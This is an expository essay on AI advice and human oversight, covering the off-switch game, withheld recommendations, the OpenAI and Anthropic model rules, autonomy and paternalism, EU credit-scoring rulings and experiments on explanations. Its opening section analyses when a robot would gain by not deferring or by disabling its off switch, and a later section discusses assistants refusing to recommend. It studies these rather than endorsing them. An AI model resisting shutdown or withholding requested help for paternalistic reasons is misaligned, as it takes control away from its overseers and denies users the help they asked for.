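Asking is worth $640 more, even though the assistant already rates refinancing as probably right, because the owner will say no only when stopping also serves the assistant's objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. They compare this to a standard theorem that free information never has negative expected value to someone who uses it well.

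The argument for asking is weaker when the human makes mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, asking is worth $4,528, which is still more than filing. At an error rate of about 12%, the advantage disappears. If the assistant is more confident and believes there is a 90% chance of a long stay, filing without asking is better once the owner is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

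Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from deferring is:

gain = *σ*² × (responsiveness) − |*μ*| × (chance of being overruled)

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human becomes, on average, to allow an action as its value rises. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's responsiveness. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. If the robot is certain what the human wants, the first term is zero, so deferring to someone who makes mistakes can only do harm.

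A robot is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain would reason the same way about a competent adult.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible isn't a solution either, because it then can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a follow-up by other researchers, summarizes this finding by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues as the need for a fine balance.

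The game leaves out the burden of interrupting the human, and the robot can learn about the human's wishes only by waiting for an answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult them and then decide for itself. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the game to a series of choices with a penalty for asking. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting more independently won't leave the human worse off.

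### Why an adviser should sometimes withhold a recommendation

A recommendation leaves the action to the person, but it can still distort the choice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker for whom a mistake is worse if it went against advice. For example, a doctor who misses a disease after skipping a test the AI recommended may be sued, while one who followed the AI's advice has an excuse. Loss aversion could have the same effect without a lawsuit if people judge outcomes against the recommended option and feel losses more strongly than gains.

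Suppose an unnecessary test causes a loss of 1 and a missed disease causes a loss of 4. Testing is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the AI recommends the test and the doctor expects an additional loss of 5 for wrongly skipping it, the doctor's own threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%.

Suppose a patient's probability of disease is 15% after the doctor has taken account of everything the recommendation reveals. Skipping the test has an expected loss of 0.15 × 4 = 0.60, and ordering it has one of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The doctor orders the test anyway because the recommendation has changed what they stand to lose as well as what they believe, so the decision no longer reflects what they know about the patient.

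Without the additional loss, a correctly understood recommendation can't make decisions worse on average. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, with this loss, any recommendation can be worse than none when people are very reluctant to go against the advice and know much more about the case than the AI does. The homeowner may well be in that position on how long the family will stay.

One remedy is to give the over-followed recommendation less often. Another is to add a neutral answer, such as "I don't know", from which the person learns that the case is close without getting advice they might fear contradicting. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if the neutral answer carries no additional loss, some policy using it does at least as well as either the person or the AI deciding alone.

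The case for silence is more surprising when the AI would otherwise report a risk score, because withholding the score leaves the person with less information. In one example, the AI and the person each see a number between 0 and 1, and the probability of a bad outcome is the average of the two. Both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1, so the risky option is best when the average is below one half.

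Suppose the AI's score is just above 0.5. The person should take the risky option whenever their own number is below about 0.5. But if they read the score as advice to take the safe option, and going against it carries an extra loss of 1, they take the risky option only when their number is below about 0.17. They make the wrong choice in a third of such cases. If the AI withholds scores close to 0.5, the person learns that the AI's evidence is evenly balanced and returns to a cut-off of 0.5. They lose very little information, because a score that close to 0.5 gives almost no indication of which option is better.

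For someone who feels no additional loss, withholding the score only makes decisions worse. The argument also depends on people interpreting the silence correctly and agreeing with the designer about how bad each mistake is. If they disagree, extra obedience may improve the outcome by the designer's standards but not by those of a homeowner with different priorities. Experiments on withheld advice test whether real people benefit.

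The model also supports telling people what a choice depends on rather than what to do. McLaughlin and Spiess's results suggest that when the AI can share its probability estimate, adding a recommendation only distorts the decision. If the AI says "It pays off if you stay at least 40 months", the owner can compare that with their own plans and decide not to refinance without going against a recommendation.

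### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Two companies have published documents that tell their models how to handle such choices. Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its GPT models should behave, and the current version came out on October 29, 2026. But OpenAI says its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

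The two documents take similar positions on stating assumptions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec includes new guidance on using past conversations and memories to work out what people intend, and calls for models to be truthful about their uncertainty. The mortgage assistant would therefore use the remark about the daughter's school but admit that it is guessing about the long stay.

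*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, says Claude should convey beliefs with no more confidence than it has and volunteer information the user would want. Claude should also avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

They tell Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", and they count unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. This is Horvitz's trade-off without the thresholds. They also tell Claude to weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be, which roughly corresponds to *p* and *L*. The list omits *d*, the chance that the person will notice a mistake if Claude asks. An assistant following the list could therefore ask for approval from someone who has stopped reading its requests, and treat that approval as a real check.

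The models leave out timing. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should ideally raise concerns before starting a task, as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation instead of stopping halfway. In the mortgage case, a question about the family's plans is more useful before the owner has paid the application fee.

Written rules leave a lot to judgement in close cases, and examples could help to settle them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't show the model what to do in difficult cases.

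The constitution partly allows the silence that McLaughlin and Spiess recommend, since Claude may keep its opinions to itself and should encourage independent thinking. But Askell and Carlsmith regard deliberately vague answers, given to placate people or avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. An assistant could withhold a recommendation honestly by saying that the decision is too close for it to recommend either option.

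The constitution differs most from the off-switch game in how it treats confidence. In the game, a robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident, and no reason if it is certain and the human makes mistakes. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to undermine human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning", because training may have left it with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The game can't represent that danger because it assumes that the robot aims to benefit the human.

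This rule protects the ability of people with legitimate authority to stop or correct an AI system, but it doesn't require Claude to get a user's permission for every action. According to KIberblick, the revised Model Spec similarly requires models to remain correctable and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

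## What makes a choice one's own and when help becomes paternalism

Being able to stop an AI system doesn't make a person the author of what it does, and neither does clicking "yes" on a recommendation that comes with no explanation. Philosophers disagree about what more authorship requires.

### Three accounts of authorship

Joseph Raz built a theory of political freedom on the idea of authorship. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he writes, "An autonomous person is part author of his own life" (quoted in Burra, 2016, *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*). The word "part" matters because nobody controls everything that happens to them. Raz is also judging a whole life of many decisions, so one careless click doesn't make a person unfree.

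An autonomous life requires the mental abilities to plan and choose, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz describes a man trapped in a pit who can choose only among trivial things, and a hunted woman who can think only about staying alive. Both make choices all day, but neither is autonomous because neither has an adequate range of options. Independence is a separate condition because, as Burra explains, someone can manipulate a person without removing any of their options. A mortgage assistant could list every loan on the market and still violate a homeowner's independence by frightening them into taking one.

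In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin instead describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires, and to accept or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. An owner who wants a lower monthly payment may ask whether that should decide the matter, given that they also hope to be free of debt by retirement. If they still accept the desire after reflection, the choice is theirs, even if the idea came from an adviser. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, people need to be able to assess their values critically, but they needn't be the ultimate source of them.

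One objection is that something must also make the higher-order preference the person's own. If that requires endorsement by a still higher preference, the series never ends. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes theories that answer this by appeal to how a person's attitudes fit together from those, like Dworkin's, that appeal to the procedure that produced them.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) raise a related objection in *Autonomy by Design*. An account that checks a choice against the person's present values assumes that those values were formed authentically, but an AI system may have helped form them. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with a writing assistant that was biased for or against it. Both the participants' posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards the assistant's view. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their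 existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view. Someone influenced in this way could reflect sincerely and still endorse a value that came from the assistant. Buijsman and colleagues therefore require, at a minimum, that people be able to become aware that their values have shifted.

Their own account divides autonomy within one area of life, such as medicine or finance, into two components. The first is skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements in that area. The second is authentic value-formation, the capacity to form values in that area that are really one's own.

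Competence depends partly on knowing when to stop trusting a tool. A radiologist who sees a patient breathe during a scan knows that the image will be poor. AI systems seldom give such signs, so users can't easily tell when to question the output. Skills can also fade or fail to develop. In one study, students gave better feedback on each other's work with AI prompts, but when the prompts stopped, their comments became shorter and more generic.

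Buijsman and colleagues propose several remedies:

- **Failure warnings.** The system alerts the user when a case is unlike its training data, or when there is evidence it hasn't considered.
- **Separate tasks.** People do work of their own instead of correcting the AI's. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and either could flag a patient.
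- **Practice without AI.** Professionals regularly do the task unaided, as pilots do.
- **Positive friction.** The interface slows people down at points where they should reflect on their values.
- **Adaptation.** The system adjusts to the user's values, so that the user doesn't drift towards the system's.

They acknowledge that the warnings, the training and the friction still need testing. They also don't regard every loss of skill as a problem, since few people miss the mental arithmetic that calculators replaced. A homeowner who refinances twice in a lifetime can safely leave the sums to software. But how long the family wants to live in the house is a question about values, where the second component matters more.

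### Whether questions keep people in charge

Koralus thinks AI should support authorship by asking questions, as a good philosophy tutor does. Suppose you believe that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks whether you know it is noon when it is noon and your watch shows noon, but the watch has stopped. Most people conclude that they don't know, and revise their definition. Although someone else asked the question, the change of mind is their own because they used their own judgment to reach it.

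Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium" ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). A judgement is in equilibrium if it would survive an appropriate range of questions. People needn't work through them all, which would be paralysing, but they should respond to those that arise. Someone in a hurry who orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby would probably make the same choice after long reflection. If they change their order because a banner announces today's most popular dish, the new choice probably wouldn't survive questioning, because fear of missing out isn't a reason they would stand by.

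Questions can manipulate people, as in "Can you really afford to miss these rates?" Koralus accepts this and requires the system itself to seek the truth, but users can't observe whether it does. Even an honest tutor's opinions determine which questions the tutor asks. Koralus rightly says the student remains free to answer them differently, but the student can't answer a question that nobody asks. For example, a lender's assistant could ask ten fair questions about monthly payments and none about fees.

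Koralus would let users own their assistants and choose among competing sets of questions. That helps people who can tell a good set from a bad one, but a first-time borrower probably can't. The definition of equilibrium suggests a more direct check, which is to raise the questions the assistant left out and see whether the person's judgement changes. Two people in the same financial position could both keep their judgements and still decide differently from each other, so the check tests whether a judgement is the person's own, not whether it is correct.

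Koralus says that an observation can raise an issue just as well as a question can. If so, the case for Socratic AI supports disclosing what advice depends on as much as it supports asking questions. For example, "It pays off if you stay at least 40 months" prompts the owner to think about moving, without the assistant pretending it has no information to offer.

### Paternalism, epistemic paternalism and nudges

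Dworkin's 1971 essay *Paternalism* defines paternalism roughly as interfering with a person's liberty of action for reasons that concern only that person's good. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are a standard example. Because the definition depends on the reason for interfering, an assistant that hides the cheapest loan to earn a commission is acting badly but not paternalistically.

It is easy to present a paternalistic rule as serving some other purpose. Dworkin notes that a Rhode Island court upheld a helmet law partly because injured riders might become a public expense, and he considers this reasoning very dubious. A company can similarly describe a rule meant to protect users from themselves as a rule about legal liability. One test is whether the company would keep the rule if liability were the only reason for it.

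Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in John Stuart Mill. One is that people usually know their own interests best, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. The other is that choosing is valuable in itself. Better AI weakens only the first argument, since a good enough adviser may predict what will benefit someone more accurately than that person can.

Dworkin still allows some paternalism, as a kind of insurance that rational people would take out against their own lapses. The case is strongest when a decision is far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. Whoever interferes must prove the need for it and use the least restrictive method that works, even if it costs more. Dworkin was writing about legislation, which is harder to avoid than an app, but both limits apply well to interface design.

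Paternalism can also restrict information. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, describes epistemic paternalism as interfering with other people's inquiries in order to improve what they believe or know. The idea goes back to a 1991 paper by Alvin Goldman, who considered the seemingly obvious rule that you should share all the relevant evidence you control with someone who is making up their mind about a question, if you can do so with negligible effort or expense. Joshi illustrates the exception with a judge who keeps certain evidence from a jury. Rules of evidence can exclude hearsay or a defendant's past crimes because jurors may give them too much weight and reach a less accurate verdict.

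The judge's example doesn't justify the practice everywhere. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks why improving someone's beliefs is valuable. If it is valuable because it makes their life go better, then interfering to improve their beliefs is ordinary paternalism and needs the usual justification. If knowledge is valuable for its own sake, it is hard to see why that would entitle anyone to interfere. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* argues that more than true belief is at stake. This matters for AI advice because an interface could lead more people to the right answer while fewer of them understand it.

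Joshi also makes the practical objection that pieces of evidence interact, so controlling one can distort a person's reasoning about something else. Suppose an assistant stays silent whenever a decision is close, as McLaughlin and Spiess's model sometimes implies it should. An owner who doesn't know the policy may conclude that the assistant gives poor advice about mortgages, and then ignore its warning about a hidden fee.

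A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. Koralus gives the example of an employer who enrols staff in a pension by default but lets them opt out. Nudges often have a paternalistic aim, since someone has decided what people should choose, but they interfere much less than a ban. In the mortgage interface, preselecting "Yes, file it" is a nudge, greying out the other loans restricts options, and hiding the break-even period to stop the owner worrying is epistemic paternalism.

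Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of nudges, argues that they are inevitable because every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus replies that an arrangement nobody designed differs from one built to steer people, just as the streets of an old town differ from a planner's grid. Koralus also warns that if an AI nudges each user differently, users have no shared experience to object to, whereas they can argue in public about a warning label that everyone sees.

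### Four designs that might be paternalistic

Suppose the assistant has concluded that refinancing is the better option, and the owner asks for its recommendation. The assistant shows the figures but hides the recommendation so that the owner will work through the decision, for the owner's own benefit. This breaks Goldman's rule as clearly as the judge does, because the recommendation is relevant evidence and sharing it would take no effort.

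The best reply to the charge of paternalism is prior consent. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later pleas for release, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. Dworkin thinks the crew were entitled to refuse him. An owner who has switched on a "let me think first" setting is in a similar position. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* treats failure to consult the person as a necessary part of paternalism, so on its account following that setting wouldn't be paternalism.

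But the consent has to cover the specific measure. Odysseus gave a specific order, whereas accepting a clause in an app's terms of service is closer to agreeing to whatever the app might do. Odysseus also foresaw why he would change his mind. An owner who asks for the recommendation because the lender's offer expires tonight isn't giving in to temptation, so the setting should include a "show me anyway" button.

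*Forcing an answer first* means the owner must enter their own decision before the advice appears, which delays information but doesn't deny it. Koralus observes that a form employees can't skip may count as coercive, because it keeps them from whatever else they wanted to do. Experiments can test whether the extra thinking improves decisions, but the objection would stand even if it did.

The best defence of paternalism is that it serves the person's own long-term aims. Dworkin sees no theoretical problem in restraining smokers who want to quit but lack the willpower, since this helps them achieve their own goal. The practical problem is that not every smoker wants to quit. Users of AI advice also differ in their aims, since a trainee accountant may want to practise a calculation that a homeowner only wants done.

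An assistant that guesses at such aims may also become hard to understand. *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in which following people's idealised preferences carries this risk, while following their exact preferences can trap them in poor routines. Asking users whether they want to practise avoids much of the guesswork.

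The argument changes when someone else bears the risk. A hospital that makes radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's does so mainly for the patients. Dworkin calls restricting one group for the good of another "impure" paternalism, but only when the people protected could have avoided the harm by their own choice. A ban on manufacturing cigarettes qualifies because smokers could choose not to smoke. A patient can't avoid a misread scan, so the hospital's rule is ordinary protection from harm. Motives can also be mixed. In *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, Croce gives the example of a health department that requires clinicians to use prediction models so that they don't overestimate their own expertise. This is meant to correct the clinicians' beliefs, but their patients presumably benefit too.

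*Reasons that can't be skipped* respect Goldman's rule because they don't withhold anything, but they do take time and attention. Dworkin's discussion of smoking supports them up to a point, because education and warnings are the right response when people don't know the facts. Once the owner has read that the advice assumes a 40-month stay, that justification no longer applies, and requiring them to read it again needs a different justification.

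Koralus also asks who is giving the warning. A health agency may put unpleasant labels on sugary drinks, but few people would buy a personal assistant that did the same. Koralus cites research in which such labels had only a small effect on people with poor self-control and a stronger effect on people without that problem, who disliked the labels.

The interface can answer most of this objection by showing the reasons once and letting the user close them. Dworkin's principle of the least restrictive alternative suggests going further and putting the decisive assumption on the button, as in "File, assuming we stay at least 40 months". The user then sees the most important reason without an extra screen.

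Repeating a permission request after the user has opted out is the hardest design to defend. A user who sets a standing rule, such as "don't ask me before requesting quotes", has considered the matter and refused to be asked. An assistant that keeps asking in case they regret the rule is overriding that explicit decision for the user's own good. By Dworkin's standard, the designer has to prove the need with more than a general feeling that people ought to be careful.

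Protecting third parties is a much better reason to ask despite a standing rule. If two people own the house, one can't waive the other's right to be asked before the assistant shares their joint income with a lender. A request may also look like one the user has already approved when it is actually new. Permission to collect free quotes doesn't cover an application with a $300 fee, so asking about the fee respects the standing rule.

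### When refusing to recommend is paternalistic

An assistant that never recommends anything can be paternalistic, even though this may seem the safest way to keep choices the user's own, since it can't push anyone towards an option. Refusing is paternalistic when the user has asked for the assistant's view, the assistant has a well-supported one, and it withholds that view so that the user will learn or won't become dependent. Deciding to take advice is also a choice, and people who take advice from doctors and lawyers still direct their own lives.

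An assistant isn't being paternalistic if it refuses to recommend a choice because it has no good answer. If the decision depends on whether the family wants to move, the assistant can say so and give the 40-month figure. Refusing for fear of a lawsuit isn't paternalistic either, though it may be unhelpful. In each case, the assistant should give its real reason, because saying "only you can decide this" is misleading if it is refusing for fear of a lawsuit.

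### When the decision is about someone else

In the examples so far, the person using the interface also lives with the result. But often the user is deciding about someone else, as a loan officer does about an applicant or a caseworker about a family. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on human oversight concentrates on whether the professional exercises good judgement and neglects whether the person subject to that judgement can understand, question and reshape it. The mortgage interface could work perfectly for a loan officer and still leave the applicant with a one-line refusal.

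Ji's larger argument uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between "opting" and "drifting". A person opts when they knowingly confront a decision that will change their life and can't easily be undone. They drift when they reach the same future through small steps, without noticing that they are becoming committed. AI can make drifting look like opting, because the person clicked, applied and accepted at every stage. The danger is greatest for people with few other advisers, for whom a suggestion may become "the dominant map of the future". This is a reason to be cautious about making recommendations to them, but they also lose the most when an assistant refuses to help.

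Ji demands that systems disclose which aspects of a future they can't predict, that their advice fit people's actual circumstances, and that institutions help people return to paths that bad advice closed off. The argument is conceptual and doesn't show how often the illusion occurs. The demands are broad, so a designer would still have to work out how to apply them to a particular screen.

NarxCare, which Buijsman and colleagues discuss, is a practical example of the objection. This American system helps doctors judge whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted. It counts a person's entire history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. The doctor may then see a high score without knowing the reason, which the patient could explain. A failure warning for the doctor could flag prescriptions from vets, but giving the patient a chance to explain would also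 catch errors that the designers didn't anticipate. Doctors who prescribe more than the system advises may also be labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences, so they are not entirely free to disagree with it.

European courts have had to rule on who makes the decision in such an arrangement. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank made the decision.

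Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect people. In December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court also said that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA, the credit agency that calculated it, wouldn't have to.

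Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, and the person must have safeguards. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid basis for SCHUFA's scoring.

The ruling means that putting a human at the end of the process doesn't automatically make the decision a human one. It doesn't specify how much influence is too much, and neither a high rate of agreement with the score nor an approval log can settle that alone. A more revealing test is whether the loan officer ever lends when the score is poor but the rest of the file is good. If the officer never does, the score determines the decision.

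A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), addressed what the applicant is entitled to know. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated their credit as too weak. The Court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. This amounts to a legal requirement for a faithful explanation, which a plausible justification composed afterwards wouldn't meet.

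The Court added that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company might meet the requirement by telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which would show them what the decision depended on. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

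## Experiments on showing reasons and editing assumptions

A right to an explanation is most useful if the explanation helps people recognise bad advice. To test whether explanations do this, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong, show only some of them the reasons behind it, and count how often each group follows the right advice and the wrong advice. They need separate counts because reasons that make people follow both kinds more often have only made them more compliant.

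### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, ran an experiment on decisions in which people have information that an AI assistant lacks, such as a homeowner's job offer in another city when the assistant is advising on a mortgage. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and participants learned from ten past hiring decisions what the employer wanted. A formula determined whether hiring was the right choice.

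Participants judged 20 candidates on those two scores, then another 20 with a third score for "personality fit", which stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone. The AI (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) never saw this third score, which had the most weight in the formula. Before the second half, the researchers told participants that the AI lacked the score and retrained them on the ten past cases with it included. For each candidate, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision at either stage and received no feedback between rounds.

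The groups differed only in what they saw before the recommendation. The first saw a spinner and the words "AI is thinking", the second read one line of argument, and the third read three. A typical argument for rejecting a candidate was that the employer had already turned down someone with the same experience and a better education.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
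| Agreement with the AI, first half | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, second half | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy from first half to second | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups became more accurate with the third score and agreed with the AI less often. But the groups that read reasoning moved away from the AI less and improved less. The amount of reasoning made no detectable difference to agreement. The effect on each person was small, at four percentage points, or less than one extra agreement in 20 candidates. It is still surprising, because participants had already made their own decision, knew which score was missing, and read arguments that couldn't take it into account.

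The smaller improvement among participants shown the AI's reasoning may come partly from a higher starting point, and not only from worse decisions in the second half. Chen, Gao and Liang report that the reasoning slightly raised accuracy in the first half, when participants knew no more than the AI and usually did well to agree with it.

The reasoning shown to participants was also more one-sided than a model's reasoning usually is. Gemini's full reasoning was too long to read, so the researchers had a model condense it. They asked for three reasons "that support the final decision" in the extensive version and ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide" in the brief one. Chat products also abbreviate their models' reasoning, so the result is relevant to them, but people might respond differently to a summary that kept the model's doubts.

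The experiment also didn't test a reminder beside each recommendation, such as "I haven't seen this candidate's personality score". Participants got one notice, before the second half began. A dependency disclosure would show participants what information the AI lacked each time they had to decide whether it mattered.

### How reasons win agreement

One possible explanation is that reasons change what people think of the adviser as well as the advice. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people, who each judged whether 12 used cars were worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's advice. About half also saw which features of the car had raised or lowered the AI's estimate. The researchers altered the AI's input data so that its advice was right only half the time.

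They then asked participants how clearly the AI had presented its reasoning, how competent it was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Participants who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the ways in which this impression was related to switching from a right answer to a wrong one:

- **Directly:** people who found the AI more transparent made fewer such switches (−0.26).
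- **Through trust:** they also thought the AI more competent, which went with more switches (+0.21).
- **Through responsibility:** they held the AI more responsible for the result, which also went with more switches (+0.22).

The two harmful routes outweighed the helpful one, for a total of +0.17, the same as the total for switches from a wrong answer to a right one. People who found the AI transparent followed it more whether its advice was good or bad, so they were no better at telling the two apart.

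Someone who reads the AI's reasons and concludes that the AI is responsible for the result has less authorship of the choice, even though they made the final selection.

But the evidence for these routes is indirect. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they couldn't assign trust or a sense of responsibility, and they measured both after the task. Some participants may have followed the AI first and decided afterwards that it must have been competent. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and accepting false advice was 0.105, which is too weak to distinguish from no effect in a sample of 200. The study gives a plausible account of how explanations can help and harm at once, but it doesn't establish that they did harm overall.

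Showing reasons may also draw people's attention away from the decision itself. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked participants' eyes as they considered AI advice about a hospital shift plan. When explanations were on screen, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They liked the explanations, and several said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. But the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were. Asking users whether explanations help is therefore a poor way to learn their effects.

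The best evidence from real work is a field experiment reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 228 people made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations entered in a global health competition run by MIT Solve, an organisation that supports social ventures. Some people worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

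Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it recommended rejection. Written rationales made them still more likely to follow the AI, but did not improve their decisions more than the recommendation alone did. Lane and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow a rationale when it was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. They also saw signs that the rationales led screeners to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

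In the 2025 version of the study, both groups with AI did better than people working alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes more recent findings from the study, in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. Adding rationales did not improve decisions in either version. According to Wright, the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice, and led screeners to turn down entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

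An organisation may find it hard to notice when a screener wrongly rejects a good entry at the first stage, because that entry may never get a second look. If the screener wrongly advances a weak entry, someone at the next stage can catch it.

### Sources and contradictions

An AI can support an answer by explaining it or by linking to outside sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared the two. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, along with answers from an AI called Theta. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

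The last column below averages people's accuracy across right and wrong answers from the AI.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, people agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often than its right ones. This is because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

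Explanations raised agreement whether the AI was right or wrong. Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and, if anything, raised agreement with right ones. Explanations also made participants less curious. When the AI was right, 71% of participants had a follow-up question after a bare answer, but only 28% did after an explanation. The figures were nearly the same when the AI was wrong, which is when a follow-up question would have been most useful.

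Sources helped even though people opened at least one only about a quarter of the time. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against the AI because a source contradicted it. Others said they found an answer more credible merely because it had links. The sources in this study were real, relevant and mostly accurate. If an assistant cited poor pages in support of a wrong answer, this effect would be dangerous, because the links would reassure users without helping them correct the error.

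The best design depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, where it was right half the time, people did best with sources alone. If it were right nine times out of ten and people agreed with it at the same rates as in the table, average accuracy would be about 69% with sources alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both. Explanations do well in this calculation because they make people agree more often with an AI that is usually right. But they would also lead to more mistakes in the tenth of cases where the AI is wrong, which is when the person's judgement is most needed.

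Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers with such contradictions than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. This is suggestive at best, because there were only three cases and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random. It does fit with what Lane's team found about consistency, since people are more likely to agree with a coherent explanation, even though it can still be wrong.

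### What makes a reason checkable

A reason is persuasive if it makes the advice more believable, and checkable if the reader can compare it with something that doesn't depend on the AI, with no more effort than they are willing to make. "This lender has an excellent reputation" may persuade a homeowner, but checking it would take an evening. To check "The fees are $4,000 and you save $100 a month, so you break even after 40 months", the homeowner only has to do one division and look at the lender's quote. Checking "I assumed you'll stay several years" takes no work, because the homeowner already knows whether it is true.

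Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. The stakes also affect how carefully people check. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) give the example that people check more carefully when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email than when they are labelling the mood of a tweet.

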